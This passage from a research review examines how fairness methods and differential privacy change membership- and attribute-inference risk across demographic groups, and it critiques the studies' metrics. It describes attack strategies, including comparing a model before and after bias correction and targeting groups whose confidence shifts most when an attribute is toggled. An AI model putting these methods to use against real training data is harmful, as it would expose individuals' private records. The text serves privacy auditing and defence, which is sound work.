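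These are accuracies, so part of the gap may come from recognising non-members. Truex and colleagues point out that such models do badly on new photographs of minority faces, which makes those non-members easy to spot. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack with 89.9% accuracy could flag every member and 20% of non-members. If 1% of candidates were members, its precision would be about 5%. An attack with the same accuracy could also flag no non-members.

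In *Privacy for All*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) defined "vulnerability disparity" as the difference between two groups' true-positive rates. They found disparities by race and sex in decision trees trained on four data sets, covering income, reoffending (two versions) and Texas hospital stays. They attributed these largely to how the groups' records were distributed in the training data. Their remedy, FairPick, reweights the data to make the groups more alike.

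A weakness of the definition is that a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate. On one of the reoffending data sets, the attack had 96% recall and 63% precision with equal numbers of members and non-members, so it also flagged about 56% of non-members. Suppose an attack flagged 96% of members and 94% of non-members in one group, and 60% of members and 10% of non-members in another. The first group would count as more vulnerable, although being flagged in that group is almost no evidence of membership.

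### Models constrained to treat groups equally

Developers sometimes change a model so that its errors do not fall more heavily on one group. Equalised odds, a common requirement, means that people with the same true outcome face the same error rate whatever their group. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) asked whether meeting this requirement makes models reveal more about their training data.

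The experiment began with 2,500 artificial records, about 50 of them in a subgroup on which the ordinary model performed poorly. The constrained model classified 81% of this subgroup's training records correctly, up from 48%, but only 54% of its new records, up from 42%. It had met the requirement largely by memorising training records. The attack's accuracy on the subgroup rose from 61% to 68%, while its accuracy on the other subgroups barely changed. A different method, which adjusts a trained model's decisions, made the groups equal mainly by performing worse on a subgroup that the model had handled better. This method lowered the attack's accuracy on the poorly handled subgroup from 64% to 55%.

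Chang and Shokri then trained decision trees on real records of bank customers, law students and defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data). They divided each data set into four subgroups by protected attribute and true outcome. The table shows the attack's accuracy on the subgroup that the ordinary model served worst and on the largest subgroup.

| Data set and attribute | Worst-served subgroup's share of records | Ordinary model | Constrained model | Largest subgroup, ordinary | Largest subgroup, constrained |
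|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 12.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| COMPAS, race | 15.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% | 57.9% | 60.1% |
| COMPAS, sex | 39.9% | 56.9% | 59.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| Law school, race | 2.7% | 71.1% | 81.8% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| Law school, sex | 2.5% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 51.4% | 51.9% |

The worst-served subgroup is not always a protected minority. In the law school data divided by race, it was white students with the unfavourable outcome, and their measured exposure rose by almost 11 points. Non-white students with that outcome were already slightly more exposed, and their exposure rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. The results support the claim that forcing a model to fit a few difficult records tends to expose the people they belong to, which is narrower than the claim that fairness reduces minorities' privacy. The effect also depends on the model's capacity. With shallower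 trees, the same white students' exposure rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%.

Chang and Shokri chose each subgroup's threshold with the best-threshold method. Kulynych and colleagues checked Chang and Shokri's artificial data and judged that the method's error should largely cancel when comparing two models, so the reported rises are probably real. The accuracy levels are less certain. In the artificial data, separate thresholds raised the attack's accuracy on the smallest subgroup from 52.9% to 61.8%. Kulynych and colleagues found a false advantage of 4 points for 50 records, which corresponds to 2 points of accuracy, so chance may explain part of that gain, but probably not most of it.

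### When the attacker can compare two versions

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*. They trained neural networks to answer yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling, then retrained them with methods that reduce bias between groups. Existing attacks did worse on the retrained models. On one data set, a standard attack's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%, and LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 0.6% to 0.2%.

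A yes-or-no classifier gives an attacker only one useful number per photograph, since its two confidence values add up to 1. The bias correction lowered that number for most training photographs and brought the scores of members and non-members closer together. But it changed members' scores more, so an attacker with access to both versions of the model can use the change as evidence of membership. An attacker might record a service's answers before and after its owner corrects it, and might prompt the correction by complaining about bias.

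| Data set, with LiRA at 0.1% false positives | Original model | Corrected model | Both compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (smiling) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| UTKFace (race) | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| FairFace (race) | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |

The comparison roughly doubles the number of members found in the original model, but the risk is still modest. With the CelebA figures, precision is 57% if one candidate in ten is a member and 11% if one in a hundred is. A developer can reduce the risk by withholding the original model's answers or by returning only the predicted label.

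These figures do not contradict Chang and Shokri's because they cover all the photographs together, and the overall rate could fall while a small subgroup became more exposed. The methods also differ. Chang and Shokri's trees could meet the requirement by memorising, whereas Tian and colleagues mainly used a method that trains on blends of pictures, which makes memorising harder.

### The 2026 audit of fairness methods

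Suleymanov and colleagues tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six real data sets and one artificial one. They attacked decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and neural networks, and averaged each result over 20 runs. No method reduced the risk in every case. A method that enforces fairness during training gave the largest reductions for random forests but did poorly on decision trees and neural networks. Another, which adjusts the finished model's probabilities, brought the attacks close to random guessing but shifted errors between groups unpredictably.

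Overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 percentage points of the original model's, while accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33 points. The smallest subgroups were generally the most exposed, with or without a fairness method.

This last finding is plausible but less secure than it appears. Two of the three attacks choose thresholds on the target's own records, which overstates the exposure of small groups, and averaging over 20 runs does not remove that bias. Suleymanov and colleagues treat the agreement of these attacks with LiRA as confirmation, but two biased methods could also agree. Their version of LiRA fits one pair of curves to each subgroup instead of each record. LiRA's strength comes from fitting each record separately, so their version may miss the most exposed individuals.

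### What differential privacy costs each group

Differential privacy protects every record, so its cap of e^ε − 1 on membership advantage also holds within each group. Once ε exceeds about 0.7, however, the cap is above 1, the largest possible advantage, and no longer limits anything. Weaker guarantees may still help in practice. Kulynych and colleagues found no significant differences between racial groups in any of their differentially private models, even at ε = 10, but their model's accuracy on Texas hospital records fell from 78% to 71% at ε = 10 and to 62% at ε = 1. Zhang and colleagues, who used true-positive rates, found that differential privacy changed the differences between groups unpredictably but did not remove them.

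Accuracy loss is uneven across groups. Suleymanov and colleagues reason that the noise is the same for everyone, but the model has less evidence about a small group, so it loses what it learned about that group first. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each subgroup gained or lost when the researchers replaced an ordinary random forest with a differentially private one, without any fairness method.

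| Data set and attribute | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Advantaged group, unfavourable outcome | Disadvantaged group, favourable outcome | Advantaged group, favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | −25.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Bank, age | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| Medical spending, race | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |
| COMPAS, race | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |

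In the artificial data, nearly all of the accuracy loss fell on the smallest subgroup, as the theory predicts. In the real data, accuracy in both groups fell sharply for people with the favourable outcome and rose slightly for the rest. The private models had apparently begun to predict the unfavourable outcome for almost everyone. The advantaged group lost more than the disadvantaged one in two of the three cases, so the loss depended more on the outcome than on the protected attribute. With some fairness methods, accuracy for a subgroup fell below 5%. Fairness measures sometimes improved at the same time, because the gaps narrowed when everyone's results got worse.

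Suleymanov and colleagues also report that, at ε = 3 and ε = 5, white defendants with the favourable outcome usually remained exposed while other subgroups stayed protected. Their detailed results contradict the claim about other subgroups. White defendants with the unfavourable outcome were not protected under any of the five training methods at ε = 3, but were protected under all five at ε = 5. The guarantee at ε = 5 is weaker and should protect them less, so this result suggests that the measurements are noisy.

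Under one criterion, a subgroup counts as protected from the attack if the attack's balanced accuracy is within two points of 50%. At 52%, an attack could identify 4% of a group's members without wrongly flagging any non-members. A strict differential privacy guarantee such as ε = 1 would rule this out, but ε = 10 would not.

### Group differences in attribute inference

Attribute attacks also work better on some groups than on others, as Mehnaz and colleagues found in 2022 when they divided training records by traits such as sex and race. Kabir and colleagues traced much of the difference to how strongly the missing trait correlates with the model's output within each group. They made 19 versions of the census data with different correlations between being married and having a high income. As the correlation grew from 0.2 to 0.9, both attacks from the 2022 study improved steadily. When Kabir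 and colleagues strengthened the correlation for women and weakened it for men, the attacks guessed women's marital status more accurately and men's less accurately.

An attacker can find the exposed group without any outside data. For each record, they fill in "married" and then "single" and note how much the model's confidence changes. If the change is typically large for a group, that group has a strong correlation, so the attacker concentrates on it. Kabir and colleagues found that these targeted attacks were substantially more accurate than the same attacks on everyone and needed far fewer queries. Their defence makes the correlation similar in every group before training.

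Kabir and colleagues created these correlations by selecting the records, so their experiments explain the mechanism but do not show how large the differences are in ordinary data. Even an attacker without access to the model can exploit a strong correlation, so an auditor needs an imputation baseline and a non-member baseline for each group. A single overall baseline would be too low for some groups and too high for others.

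### Which results need retesting

Only Tian and colleagues report the share of members found at a low false-positive rate, and their figures combine all groups. The other studies of unequal exposure use average measures. Truex and colleagues used accuracy, Chang and Shokri and Suleymanov and colleagues used balanced accuracy, and Kulynych and colleagues used membership advantage, which is equivalent to balanced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared true-positive rates without controlling the false-positive rate. Kabir and colleagues used accuracy and F1 scores, so their attacks need retesting on the guesses the attacker is most confident about.

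The retest could change the conclusions. Chang and Shokri note that their attack missed very few members of the exposed subgroup in the constrained model. If it missed almost none, its accuracy of about 69% means that it also wrongly flagged roughly 60% of the non-members. The subgroup would then be more exposed on average, but the attack would not identify any individual in it with confidence. With a stricter threshold, the attack might identify a few members with near certainty, or it might identify none.

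A retest needs many shadow models and a likelihood ratio for each record. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients from one ethnic group. An auditor who trains 256 models on random halves of the data gets about 51,200 guesses about non-members from that group, enough for about 51 false positives at a rate of 0.1%. Because the guesses come from only 400 people, the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling people instead of guesses. If the confidence interval is too wide, the auditor should report the group's result at a false-positive rate of 1% and say that the data cannot support a stricter one.
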